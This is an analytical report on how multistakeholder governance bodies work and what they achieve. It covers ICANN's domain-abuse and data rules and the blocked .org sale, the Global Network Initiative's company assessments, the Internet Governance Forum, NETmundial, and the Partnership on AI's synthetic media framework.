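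ICANN can also take most of the credit for a cheap way to settle trademark disputes over domain names. In the 1990s speculators registered names that matched companies' brands and offered to sell them to the companies. Under a 1999 ICANN policy, a trademark owner can take the name's holder to an outside panel instead of a court. The owner must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. If the owner wins, the registrar must cancel or transfer the name, unless the holder goes to court within ten working days.

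The World Intellectual Property Organization, the largest of the bodies that appoint these panels, now receives more than 6,000 complaints a year. Without ICANN's contracts, registrars would have had no duty to obey a private panel, and trademark owners would often have had to sue abroad. National laws also helped, including a 1999 American law that lets trademark owners sue over such names.

The fairness of the procedure is harder to judge. Trademark owners win the great majority of decided cases. Critics see this as a sign of bias, partly because the complainant chooses which body handles the case and these bodies compete for business. But many domain holders never reply, and trademark owners presumably bring their clearest cases, so they would probably win most cases even before neutral panels.

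### The 2024 rules on domain abuse

Criminals need a steady supply of domain names for fake bank websites and malicious software. The 2013 contract required registrars only to acknowledge reports of such abuse, as Keith Drazek of Verisign explained at a workshop summarised in *State of the DNS in 2025* (2025), published by the German internet industry association eco. Since 5 April 2024, registries and registrars have had to act promptly to stop or disrupt abuse when they have good evidence of it. The rule covers phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites) and spam that spreads any of these.

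The companies proposed this change themselves, outside the policy process. Drazek described it as a voluntary effort by responsible firms that wanted ICANN to be able to deal with bad ones. *Vote on inclusion of DNS abuse provisions in new ICANN contracts*, published by SIDN, the registry for the Dutch domain .nl, describes it as self-regulation in response to growing pressure from governments, and both accounts could be true.

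Governments supported the change but asked for edits to the text, including to the definition of abuse and the consequences of breaking the rule. ICANN put the original text to a vote. Only the companies could vote, and 80% of registries and 94% of registrars approved it.

Takedowns of malicious domains became more common after the rule took effect. According to SIDN's *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* (2025), the share of abuse reports that led to successful action rose from 84% to 94% by the end of 2024. The DNS Research Federation, a non-profit, found much lower rates when it measured how often registries or registrars disabled domains after they appeared on a list of phishing or malware sites. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the share disabled within 24 hours rose from 13% to 20%, and the share disabled within seven days from 20% to about 55%.

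The time limit matters a lot because many attacks are over within a day. DNSRF noted that the NetBeacon Institute had reported rates of 80 to 90%, and said the gap arose mainly because NetBeacon used a 30-day limit and apparently counted action by web hosts and others.

None of these figures proves that ICANN's rule caused the improvement. DNSRF's data begin five months after the rule took effect, so they can't show a before-and-after comparison. *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up* (2025), an earlier DNSRF article from the same project, cautioned that it was too early to tell. Other pressures were growing, including a new European cybersecurity directive, and some large registries and registrars had adopted a voluntary code against abuse in 2019. SIDN reports similarly good results from its own rules for .nl, which ICANN's rule does not cover. The firms that adopted the voluntary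 code would probably have removed many malicious domains without ICANN's rule, so the rule is more likely to have made a difference at firms that would not have.

For years, the .top domain, for example, had a bad reputation, but its contract did not require the registry to do anything about abuse. ICANN issued a breach notice in July 2024 and accepted in June 2025 that the registry had corrected the problem. ICANN says the registry built new systems, took action against hundreds of thousands of domains, and received markedly fewer abuse reports. DNSRF, which had no part in the enforcement, also listed .top among the registries whose 24-hour takedown rates had improved most.

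Criminals still bought large numbers of .top names. Rose and Aaron, who work for the consultancy Interisle, found that security firms had blocklisted 34.6% of the .top domains created in 2025 as malicious, compared with 4.9% of new .com domains. This is consistent with ICANN's account, because the rule requires companies to deal with abuse once they have evidence of it but doesn't stop them from selling more names to the same criminals.

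Across all generic endings, 8.5 million (10%) of the 85 million domains created in 2025 were on blocklists by May 2026. Rose and Aaron think the true number of malicious purchases may be nearer 16.8 million, or 20%. Their projection first allows for domains that security firms will list later in 2026, which brings the total to 10.1 million. They then raise that total by two thirds, because ICANN's researchers had found about two more suspicious domains in the same batch of purchases for every three on a blocklist.

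ICANN's direct enforcement reaches few domains compared with the number that end up on blocklists. In the first two years of enforcing its DNS abuse rule, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations, which led to action against more than 25,000 domains, according to ICANN figures repeated by the registrar NiceNIC in *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026). That equals about 0.3% of the domains from 2025 alone that ended up on blocklists. The comparison leaves out domains that companies removed without an investigation, perhaps because they feared one. ICANN's Board has acknowledged that compliance figures alone cannot measure the rule's overall effect.

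Some companies also profit from selling to criminals. Rose and Aaron cite a study in which each one-dollar cut in the price of a domain was associated with a 49% rise in malicious registrations. At one registrar, 88% of new registrations ended up on blocklists.

### The dispute over registration data

For years ICANN's contracts required registrars to publish the name, postal address, email address and telephone number of everyone who registered a generic domain. Police, security researchers and trademark lawyers relied on this directory, known as WHOIS, and spammers and stalkers used it too. European data protection officials warned repeatedly that it broke privacy law, but ICANN's members could not agree on a replacement.

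The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, ended the deadlock in May 2018. Eight days before it took effect, ICANN's Board issued a temporary rule that let registrars hide most personal data. ICANN still wanted registrars to collect as much data as before, and it sued EPAG, a German registrar that planned to stop collecting details of a domain's administrative and technical contacts. A court in Bonn refused to order EPAG to continue.

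A working group then drew up a permanent policy. The Council approved it in March 2019 and the Board adopted most of it two months later, but it took full effect only in August 2025. The members still disagree about who should see the hidden data. A central system for handling requests looked too expensive, so in 2023 ICANN launched a simpler service that passes requests to registrars, which decide whether to disclose anything. Governments are pressing ICANN to reconsider the 15 days that registrars have to verify a customer's contact details.

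European law thus brought about in a few months a change that ICANN had failed to make in over a decade. The episode also shows a limit of ICANN's leverage, since a registrar that fears a large fine from a regulator will not keep publishing its customers' addresses just because a private contract requires it.

### The end of American stewardship

ICANN's contract with the US Commerce Department lasted until 2016 and required the department to authorise each change to the root zone. The department almost never interfered, but it could have given the contract to someone else, which gave ICANN a reason to behave well. Other governments disliked the arrangement, and disliked it more after Edward Snowden disclosed details of American surveillance in 2013.

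In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role if ICANN's members produced a plan that did not put governments in charge. They spent two years writing one. Four American states sued to stop the handover, a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

Many participants had feared that a Board with no outside supervisor would do as it pleased. The new bylaws therefore created an "Empowered Community" of five groups, which represent generic names, country names, network numbers, individual users and governments. Acting together, they can reject ICANN's budget, reject changes to its bylaws and remove directors. Dismissing the whole Board requires the agreement of at least four of the five. The bylaws also strengthened an older procedure, the Independent Review Process, in which outside arbitrators now issue binding rulings on whether ICANN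 has broken its own articles of incorporation or bylaws.

ICANN calls the transition a key success of its model. The negotiation did succeed, since companies, governments and civil society agreed on a detailed constitution. But the agreement did not show whether the new powers would restrain the Board, and the first big test of that came with .org.

### Who stopped the sale of .org?

Charities, campaign groups and many other organisations use .org addresses, of which there were about 10 million by 2019. Public Interest Registry (PIR), a non-profit owned by another non-profit, the Internet Society, ran the .org registry. PIR's contract with ICANN capped increases in its wholesale price, then $9.93 a year for each address, at 10% a year.

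In March 2019 ICANN's staff proposed a new .org contract without the price cap. More than 3,000 people and organisations commented, and nearly all opposed it. ICANN signed the contract at the end of June anyway. It argued that the change brought .org into line with newer domain endings, that competition would restrain prices, and that domain owners could renew for up to ten years before any increase.

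That November the Internet Society announced that it would sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, had advised Ethos. Under the deal, PIR would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt.

Non-profit groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, campaigned against the sale. They feared that a for-profit owner might raise prices, sell data, or suspend websites to please a government. Hundreds of organisations signed their petition, members of the US Congress wrote letters, and in January 2020 protesters gathered outside ICANN's headquarters in Los Angeles.

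Ethos offered to add terms to PIR's contract that would limit price rises to an average of 10% a year for eight years and set up a council to protect free expression. The campaigners objected that eight years of 10% rises would take the price from $9.93 to $21.29, and they doubted that the council would be independent.

ICANN could stop the deal because PIR's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. ICANN asked for more information and extended its review several times. Meanwhile California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who supervises ICANN because it is a Californian non-profit corporation, had begun to ask questions. On 15 April 2020 he wrote to urge ICANN to reject the sale, and warned that the state would take whatever action was necessary to protect the non-profit community. ICANN postponed its decision, and on 30 April the Board refused consent. It objected to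 the debt and to replacing a non-profit with a company that would have to earn returns for its investors.

The Board made the decision, and nobody else at ICANN could have. It is less certain how much outside pressure influenced the Board. Its reasons closely resembled the campaigners' arguments, and ICANN had been asking hard questions before Becerra's letter arrived. But similar protests had failed to save the price cap less than a year earlier. One difference in 2020 was that a public official with legal authority over ICANN had told it to refuse. Becerra's letter probably made approval much riskier for the directors, although the Board might have refused without it.

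The powers created in 2016 played little part. The Empowered Community had no vote on the sale, and no group had used its power to remove a director. Becerra's authority over ICANN came from ordinary charity law, not from the transition.

### What happens after a complainant wins

In February 2020 Namecheap, a large registrar that would have to pay any higher price, asked for an independent review of ICANN's decision to remove the price cap. In December 2022 the panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws, because it had not handled the decision openly and the Board had left to staff a matter it should have decided itself. The panel did not restore the cap but suggested that the Board consider whether price controls would serve the public interest and, if so, approach the registries about them.

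Sophia Bekele writes in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that the contracts stayed as they were. Bekele is an interested party because she founded DotConnectAfrica, which applied to run .africa and won its own review in 2015. The review panel found that the Board had violated ICANN's bylaws in handling the application. ICANN resumed its evaluation, decided that the company did not have enough support from African governments, and gave .africa to a South African registry that the African Union had endorsed. DotConnectAfrica sued in California and lost. Another applicant, Dot Registry, won its review and $235,000 in costs but did not get the domain endings it wanted.

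The examples support a narrower criticism than Bekele's conclusion that the system offers no meaningful remedy even to those who win. A panel rules on whether ICANN followed its own bylaws, and ICANN can then reconsider a request fairly and still refuse it, as may have happened with .africa. But Bekele estimates that a review can cost millions of dollars in legal fees, and few people can afford that for a ruling that ICANN made its decision badly. Reviews probably make the Board more careful about procedure, but they have been much less useful to people who wanted a different result.

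### How much confidence people have in ICANN

Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, used two surveys to measure whether people accept ICANN's authority, with confidence as a proxy for legitimacy.

| | Participants in internet governance | Political and social leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 467 ICANN insiders and 62 informed outsiders | 860 people in six countries and in international organisations |
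| Dates | October 2018 to July 2019 | October 2017 to August 2019 |
| Response rate | 49% of insiders, 34% of outsiders | 32% |
| Scale | 0 (very low) to 4 (very high) | 0 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal) |
| Average for ICANN | 2.54 for insiders, 2.18 for outsiders | 1.70 |

The first survey included the question, "How much confidence do you have in the current workings of ICANN overall?" ICANN's staff and Board were the most confident, averaging 3.11 and 3.00. The people who take part in making policy averaged 2.45, about halfway between "moderate" and "high". The same insiders gave only 1.50 to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency run by governments, and 3.14 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the engineering body that writes the internet's technical standards.

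The leaders in the second survey, who had no role in internet policy, ranked ICANN fifth of 14 international bodies, just behind the United Nations and slightly ahead of the FSC, which scored 1.6. Nearly half gave no opinion or said they did not know. Confidence was much lower in the Philippines (1.27) and South Africa (1.29) than in the United States (1.93).

These results are moderately good, but they come from a narrow group of people. Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public, because so few people have heard of ICANN. People who had lost faith in it may also have stopped attending or declined an interview, which would raise the insiders' score. All the interviews took place before the public knew about the plan to sell .org.

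### Do registries and registrars run ICANN?

Critics can also point to ICANN's funding. Almost all of its income comes from fees that registries and registrars pay, so it earns more when they sell more domains, including those that criminals buy. In September 2023 the Board rejected six of seven outstanding recommendations on abuse from a security review. The seven included proposals to name the companies whose domains contributed most to abuse and to publish data on complaints. The Board also left the decision on the .org price cap to the staff, who removed it even though nearly everyone who commented opposed the change.

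Six company representatives on the Council can defeat fourteen other members, and only the companies vote on contract amendments. ICANN's defence is that everyone takes part, but these rules contradict the claim in its fact sheet on the multistakeholder model that companies, civil society, governments and technical experts "have equal say". A better defence is that the companies do not always get their way. They can't pass a policy alone, and they choose few of the directors. For example, PIR lost a billion-dollar deal, and .top had to change its systems.

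The surveys offer some evidence that the domain industry does not control ICANN. If it did, it might be more satisfied with ICANN than other groups are. Registries and registrars gave ICANN an average rating of 2.45, compared with 2.39 from civil society and 2.58 from governments, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But people can have confidence in a body that others dominate, and a company can control a regulator and still complain about it.

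The record suggests that registries and registrars can block new rules but do not fully control policy. They accepted a duty to remove abusive domains when governments were pressing for one and many large firms already had similar practices. Rules that would make it harder to sell names in bulk have moved far more slowly. The working group on checking a customer's other domains now includes four government delegates, two of them police or FBI officials. Its recommendations will need the votes of at least three of the Council's six registry and registrar members.

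## Has the Global Network Initiative changed how technology companies treat users' rights?

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has given human rights groups a rare look at how technology companies respond to governments. It has probably also made some of those companies more careful, but nobody has measured how much. GNI's board found in favour of every company in the first four rounds of assessment, and some non-member companies adopted the same practices at about the same time as members.

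### The arrest that led to GNI

In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website the Communist Party's instructions for covering the 15th anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Yahoo gave the authorities information that helped identify him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Soon afterwards Microsoft took down a Chinese journalist's blog and Google launched a censored search engine for China. Members of the US Congress summoned the companies to hearings and proposed a law against such cooperation with the Chinese authorities.

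The companies spent about two years negotiating principles with human rights groups, academics and investors, and launched GNI in October 2008. Aung (2025), in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, counts 22 founding members, including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Reporters Without Borders took part in the talks but refused to sign because it thought the principles would still allow a case like Shi's.

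That objection had some merit, because the Global Network Initiative's principles do not oblige a company to refuse every demand that violates human rights if local law requires it to comply. According to the initiative's *Assessment FAQ*, companies should obey local law and respect international human rights, and where the two conflict they should "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address" the harm. A company that receives a demand for data or censorship should ask for the demand and its legal basis in writing, interpret it narrowly, and in some cases challenge it in court.

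Companies may protect users better through decisions they make before any government demand arrives. GNI's members are supposed to assess the risks of entering a country and limit the dangers of storing personal data there. Google kept Gmail's servers out of China for this reason in 2006, two years before GNI existed.

### How an assessment works

A company that joins the Global Network Initiative assesses itself after a year. Outside assessors then assess it every two to three years, under rules in the initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024).

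The company chooses an assessor from GNI's accredited list, negotiates the fee and pays it, much as a forest owner does with an FSC auditor. In the third round the assessors were law and accounting firms, according to Access Now's *Starting from the top*. GNI bars the people who carry out an assessment from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards.

The assessor reviews the company's policies, then examines cases, usually eight, to see whether staff followed them. About half the cases should concern specific government demands. GNI's members from outside industry suggest cases, but the company and the assessor make the final choice. The assessor must explain in the report why they rejected any suggestion. The company may draft most of the report, and the assessor then checks the draft.

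Eight cases is a very small sample for a company that receives thousands of demands a year. If a company mishandled 1% of its demands and the assessor picked eight at random, the chance of finding at least one mishandled case would be 7.7% (1 − 0.99⁸). Human rights groups can improve those odds by suggesting cases that look suspicious, but they can't suggest cases that nobody outside the company knows about.

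Companies can withhold documents from assessors to protect legal privilege, trade secrets or users' privacy, and some laws forbid them to disclose a government demand at all. They also review the draft report twice and can remove confidential information before GNI's reviewers see it. The assessor must state whether it had enough access to carry out the assessment. The Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that claims of attorney-client privilege had limited what the first assessors could see.

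A task force of GNI members reads the report on a secure website and spends at least an hour reviewing it with the company and the assessor. The members then vote on whether the company is making "a good faith effort" to implement the principles "with improvement over time". This test covers effort and progress but sets no minimum standard for how well a company must protect its users.

A finding needs two thirds of all votes and at least half of the votes in each group. The company under assessment does not vote.

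| Group | Votes | Minimum needed from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 3 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 3 | 2 |
| Academics | 2 | 1 |
| Investors | 1 | 1 |
| All groups | 12 | 8 |

Either two non-governmental organisations or the only investor can therefore deny a company a favourable finding. But an adverse finding appears to need the same majority, so at least three companies would have to vote against another company, knowing that they will be assessed too. GNI's board then makes the final decision, and companies hold six seats on it, as many as the other three groups combined.

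The public learns much less than the reviewers. GNI publishes the board's finding and a summary that combines cases and omits some names. GNI says in its *Assessment Reports* that companies need this secrecy to keep resisting governments. Each company also describes its own result in a format it chooses, but it must avoid words such as "compliance" and "pass" if it does so before the round is over.

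When an assessor finds a compliance problem, the company must make a plan to correct it. The board can also put a company under special review, initially for up to 120 days, or end its membership as a last resort.

### Thirty findings in the companies' favour

In the first four rounds, GNI's board made 30 findings, and all of them were favourable.

| Round | Companies assessed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
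| 2013/14 | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo | All compliant |
| 2015/16 | Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Yahoo | All compliant |
| 2018/19 | Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Millicom, Nokia, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, Telia, Verizon Media, Vodafone | All making good-faith efforts |
| 2021/22 | BT, Ericsson, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia, Orange, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone, Yahoo | All making good-faith efforts |

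The new wording did not make the test stricter or looser. Global Network Initiative (2016) explained that "compliant" already meant that a company was making good-faith efforts and improving over time.

There is no public record of GNI expelling a company. BT, Millicom, Telefónica and Vodafone each took part in one round and were not listed for the next, but the board had found in favour of all four.

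A perfect record could mean that only conscientious companies join, or that members fix their problems before the vote. It could also mean that the test is very hard to fail, and two cases suggest this is at least part of the explanation.

In July 2016 the initiative's board found Yahoo compliant for the second time. Three months later Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly searched all its customers' incoming email in 2015 on behalf of American intelligence. Yahoo called the article misleading. If Reuters was broadly right, the board had approved a company that was hiding one of its most important privacy decisions, perhaps because the law required secrecy.

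The other case is Telenor, a Norwegian company that ran a mobile network in Myanmar when the army seized power in 2021. Telenor sold the network, along with the records of about 18 million customers, to buyers that included a local firm with reported military links. Hundreds of civil society groups objected. Telenor said it could not stay because the army wanted it to switch on surveillance equipment. The board found in Telenor's favour in the 2021/22 round. The company may well have acted in good faith, but that did little to reassure customers who feared the army.

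### What assessors could not see

In June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency (NSA) obtained users' data from technology companies. The companies included Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, as well as Facebook, which had joined GNI a month earlier. The law barred them from discussing the secret orders for this data. Seven months later, GNI published the results of its first round of assessments. Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* reported that all three founding companies were in compliance.

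Secrecy had hidden companies' resistance to government surveillance as well as their cooperation. In 2007 and 2008 Yahoo fought a surveillance order in a secret court, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost and complied. The public did not learn of the threat until 2014.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a founding member of GNI, resigned in October 2013. EFF said it could no longer sign joint statements when the government had barred the companies from telling it how their security had been compromised. It also doubted that even an independent audit could uncover what governments were doing in secret. Later that month the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had tapped the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's, apparently without the companies' knowledge, so an assessor with access to every document at either company could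 have missed it.

GNI could not change secrecy laws itself, so it lobbied for reform. In July 2013 it joined a public letter calling for more transparency about surveillance (Global Network Initiative, 2013). In November it backed a call for reform by six technology companies and urged Congress to protect people outside the United States too (Global Network Initiative, *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms*, 2013). In January 2014, after several companies had sued, the government let them publish rough numbers of secret orders. Congress passed some surveillance reforms in 2015. GNI was one member of a large coalition, and the leaks probably did far more to cause these changes.

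The New York University Stern Center for Business and Human Rights resigned later, in February 2016, for reasons that had less to do with the law. Its directors wrote in *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership* (Labowitz and Posner, 2016) that GNI lacked resources, staff and a shared vision. They wanted "a credible and transparent system" for evaluating companies.

GNI made its largest changes to assessments in 2024, eight years after that letter. Previously, only board members reviewed the reports. Now any GNI member that completes training and accepts the secrecy rules can join the committee that reviews companies, and GNI picks each task force from the committee at random, according to the *GNI Annual Report 2024*. More human rights groups can therefore read the reports and question the companies. The public still can't read them, and no change to GNI's procedures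 could have solved the problem that made EFF leave.

### Which changes can GNI take credit for?

Regular reports on how many demands a company receives from governments are among the clearest improvements since 2008. If membership in the Global Network Initiative had been the main cause, we would expect members to have started publishing them well before other companies.

| Company | First transparency report | GNI member at the time? |
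|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2010 | Yes |
| Twitter | July 2012 | No |
| Microsoft | March 2013 | Yes |
| Facebook | August 2013 | Yes |
| Yahoo | September 2013 | Yes |
| Apple | November 2013 | No |
| Verizon | January 2014 | No |
| AT&T | February 2014 | No |

Google was first, which fits the idea that GNI helped. But Microsoft and Yahoo started more than four years after GNI's launch, and later than Twitter. The last five companies in the table all started within nine months of Snowden's first leaks, and three of them were not members. Fear of losing customers' trust is a more likely explanation for that rush than GNI's principles.

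Members and non-members have both resisted government demands. Microsoft, a member, spent more than four years fighting an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Apple, which was not a member, refused in 2016 to help the FBI break into a dead gunman's iPhone. Both companies could afford long court cases and had a commercial interest in being seen to protect their customers.

A simple comparison of members with non-members could also understate GNI's influence. If Apple and Twitter copied practices that GNI's members had developed, the two groups would look alike even though GNI had improved both. There is no good evidence on how often this happened.

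The assessments offer more direct evidence, though mostly about procedures. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes the six assessments completed in 2025, of Google, Meta, MTN, Verizon, the Wikimedia Foundation and Zoom. Verizon now requires a special legal review of high-risk demands from foreign police. Zoom was advised to set up a human rights team under a senior manager, and MTN, an African mobile operator, was advised to simplify its human rights handbook for non-expert local staff. In later rounds, assessors check whether companies have acted on such advice, so GNI can plausibly claim some credit when they do. It is much harder to establish whether fewer users lose their privacy as a result.

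The effects of GNI membership are also becoming harder to separate from those of law. Anjum, writing for GNI, reports that Google used risk assessments partly shaped by GNI's principles to meet its duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. GNI may have made compliance easier, but the Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, so Google would have had to assess these risks anyway.

Some companies join the Global Network Initiative (GNI) after a scandal has already forced them to change. AppLogic Networks became a full member in November 2026, according to GNI's *News & Media Releases*. Under its former name, Sandvine, it had sold network equipment that Egypt used to censor news sites. The US government restricted exports to the company in February 2024 and lifted the restriction that October, after Sandvine had begun to pull out of dozens of countries. Comparing the company's conduct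 in 2023 and 2027 would show a large improvement, but most of it happened before the company joined GNI.

GNI has helped some companies build teams and procedures for handling government demands, though at least part of this would have happened without it. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because no published study compares members with similar non-members before and after the members joined. Other multistakeholder bodies have rarely measured their effects either. MSI Integrity's *A Decade of Research Finds Systemic Failures* (2020) reports that only five of the 20 oldest bodies it examined had, in the previous five years, directly measured their impact on the people they were meant to protect.

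### More members on a small budget

GNI grew from 106 members in 2024 to 125 in 2025, according to Anjum (2026), in *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*. Seven of the 19 new members are based outside Europe and North America. The fifth round of assessments continued in 2026 with companies including Cloudflare, Ericsson, Microsoft and Nokia, and GNI plans to publish the results in 2027.

GNI's budget remains small. In 2024 it received $1.31 million and spent $1.36 million. It collected fees from companies and had grants from the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the Dutch foreign ministry and the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds. The American aid agency USAID also paid for a four-year project that ended that year.

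In 2024 GNI also began organising companies' consultations with human rights groups for a fee, including one about a company's operations in Myanmar. These consultations bring affected people into discussions that companies might otherwise hold without them. But if a member became an important customer, GNI would have a financial reason to be lenient in that member's next assessment.

### Ranking companies without their permission

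Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme, presses many of the same companies from outside. Rebecca MacKinnon, who helped found GNI, led the project, which published its first ranking in 2015. Its researchers score companies on what they publish about governance, freedom of expression and privacy. A company can't avoid a bad score by refusing to join, and anyone can check the evidence.

This method has the opposite weakness to GNI's. The researchers can see that a company promises to challenge unlawful demands, but they have no access to the files that would show whether it does. Like GNI's assessors, they cannot see secret surveillance.

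A company does not seem to need GNI membership to do well in the rankings. Twitter, which was not a member, came first among digital platforms in 2020 and 2022, even though the researchers gave companies some credit for joining a body like GNI. But its high rank placed no obligations on Twitter. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it did not publish another full transparency report until September 2024.

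Rankings influence companies more when investors act on them. Ranking Digital Rights had criticised Apple for not making a clear public commitment to freedom of expression. In February 2020, about 40% of the votes at Apple's annual meeting supported a shareholder proposal on the subject, and Apple published a human rights policy later that year. The vote was probably the more immediate reason for the policy, since directors can ignore a poor score more easily than a large share of investors.

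The two approaches now overlap. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which took over Ranking Digital Rights, joined GNI in 2024. Its staff can therefore apply to review confidential assessments of companies that it also ranks publicly, but GNI's secrecy rules would prevent them from using that information in the rankings.

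## What have forums that only discuss achieved?

GNI's board can vote on whether a company is keeping its promises, but the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which governments created at the Tunis summit, has no such power. Forums that only discuss have given people shared terms, useful contacts and draft principles, some of which later became law. They have rarely changed what a company does, and the best example of such a change followed a written pledge with a deadline.

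### A permanent meeting without powers

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) was a compromise. The UN working group that defined internet governance had proposed a forum and several ways for governments to oversee the internet. In Tunis, governments could not agree on any of the oversight options, but they accepted the forum. The IGF has met every year since 2006 and can make recommendations but not decisions.

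Anyone can register for the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), in person or online. More than 9,000 people took part in the 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, which had over 260 sessions, according to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026). A 40-person advisory group chosen by the UN Secretary-General helped plan the programme. The main written result was a set of "messages" drawn from session reports. Participants don't negotiate these messages.

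The UN used to renew the IGF's mandate for five or ten years at a time. On 17 December 2025, at the end of its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the General Assembly made the forum permanent. In the Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments also called for a stronger secretariat and asked the Secretary-General for a plan to fund it. They repeated the definition of internet governance from the 2005 talks in Tunis, so those talks at least produced a term that governments still share. The next review is due in 2035, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*.

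Permanent status did not bring the IGF secure funding. According to UN DESA's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026), the UN's regular budget will probably cover only part of the cost, and most of the money for staff, premises and activities will still have to come from elsewhere. One donor, ICANN, approved a single payment of $1 million after the review, according to CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum*. The experts at the UN DESA meeting also urged the IGF to develop clear measures of its effectiveness, which it still lacked after twenty annual meetings.

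### Did the IGF help end American stewardship of ICANN?

The IGF's supporters most often credit it with helping to prepare the 2016 transition, when the US government gave up its oversight of ICANN. The IGF Secretariat's *IGF Achievements and Impact (2005–2025)* includes a case study on the transition. *Multistakeholder Internet governance at a crossroads*, Jodi's post for the New Zealand organisation InternetNZ, summarises the secretariat's argument that the forum played a "catalytic role". People could debate the change there without the pressure of a formal negotiation. Digital Watch's *Internet Governance Forum marks 20 years of reshaping global digital policy* reports that Emily Taylor, a British researcher, also said the IGF had helped lay the groundwork.

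The claim is plausible. The IGF met in 2014 and 2015, while ICANN's members were writing their plan, and people from outside ICANN could question them about it there. Years of earlier meetings had also given officials, engineers and campaigners a chance to get to know one another.

But the transition had other strong causes besides Snowden's disclosures. The US government had said in 1998 that it intended to hand over its role eventually, and in October 2013 the heads of ICANN and the main technical bodies jointly called for faster change. Working groups outside the IGF then wrote the plan. Better evidence of the IGF's influence would be a provision of the plan that somebody first proposed there, or an official who changed position after a session. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to think that the IGF made agreement somewhat easier, but not that the transition depended on it.

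ICANN and the Internet Society (2025) also credit the IGF with helping to spread internet exchange points, where local networks pass traffic directly to each other instead of through another country. Engineers may well have found partners and advice at the forum. However, exchanges may also have spread because the Internet Society and the African Union ran programmes to train people and set them up in Africa, and because networks could save money by using them. ICANN and the Internet Society also had an interest in showing that the IGF was useful. The Internet Society's *Launch of New Report on IGF Impact* (2025) presented their findings just as the UN was preparing to review the forum's mandate.

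### Why one NETmundial succeeded and the other collapsed

In April 2014, 1,480 people from 97 countries met in São Paulo for NETmundial, a conference on the future of internet governance that Brazil organised with ICANN after Snowden's disclosures. The organisers published a draft text for comment, and at the meeting governments, companies, civil society and technical experts took turns at the microphone. After two days, the meeting produced a statement of principles and a list of further work. The outcome was not binding, and some governments, including Russia's, did not support it. Still, it showed that a large and mixed group could agree on a text quickly, whereas the IGF doesn't try to agree on texts.

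That November, ICANN, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee and the World Economic Forum launched the NETmundial Initiative to put the principles into practice. They planned a council of 25 members and gave themselves three of its five permanent seats. Critics compared this arrangement to the UN Security Council. The Internet Society and the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the development of technical standards, refused to support the initiative. Others feared it would compete with the IGF or give business leaders too much influence.

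The organisers dropped the permanent seats but never won back the support they had lost. ICANN and the World Economic Forum withdrew, and the council shut down in July 2016. Registries have too much to lose by leaving ICANN, but the Internet Society lost nothing by staying out of the Initiative. A forum without leverage needs people to accept it from the start, and reserving seats can lose it that acceptance before it has done anything.

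The original meeting's influence lasted longer. Participants at a follow-up in São Paulo in April 2024 agreed on guidelines for running multistakeholder processes, and the UN General Assembly took note of them in its 2025 review. In UN language, "taking note" is weak recognition that does not commit governments to anything.

### The Partnership on AI and its case studies

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 so that companies, researchers, the media and civil society could work out good practice together. The Partnership cannot punish its members. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitudes of its member companies.

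The Partnership later made more specific requests in its February 2023 framework for synthetic media, meaning images, video and sound that AI has generated or altered. The framework recommends, for example, that companies tell audiences when content is synthetic and get consent from people whose likeness they use. Its first ten supporters included Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok. Supporters also agreed to provide a case study of how they had applied the framework.

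In the published cases, organisations used the same guidelines and reached different decisions. The BBC used AI to replace the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, so that viewers could see their expressions without recognising them. Canada's public broadcaster, CBC, considered using AI to hide a source's identity and decided against it, partly because it worried about the audience's trust. Both decisions could be right, and an editor facing the same choice could learn from them.

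Meta's case describes a mistake in how it labeled images. In 2024 the company began to label some images "Made with AI", and photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching. Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Other companies can use the case to avoid the same problem, but Meta acted because of the complaints, not because of the Partnership.

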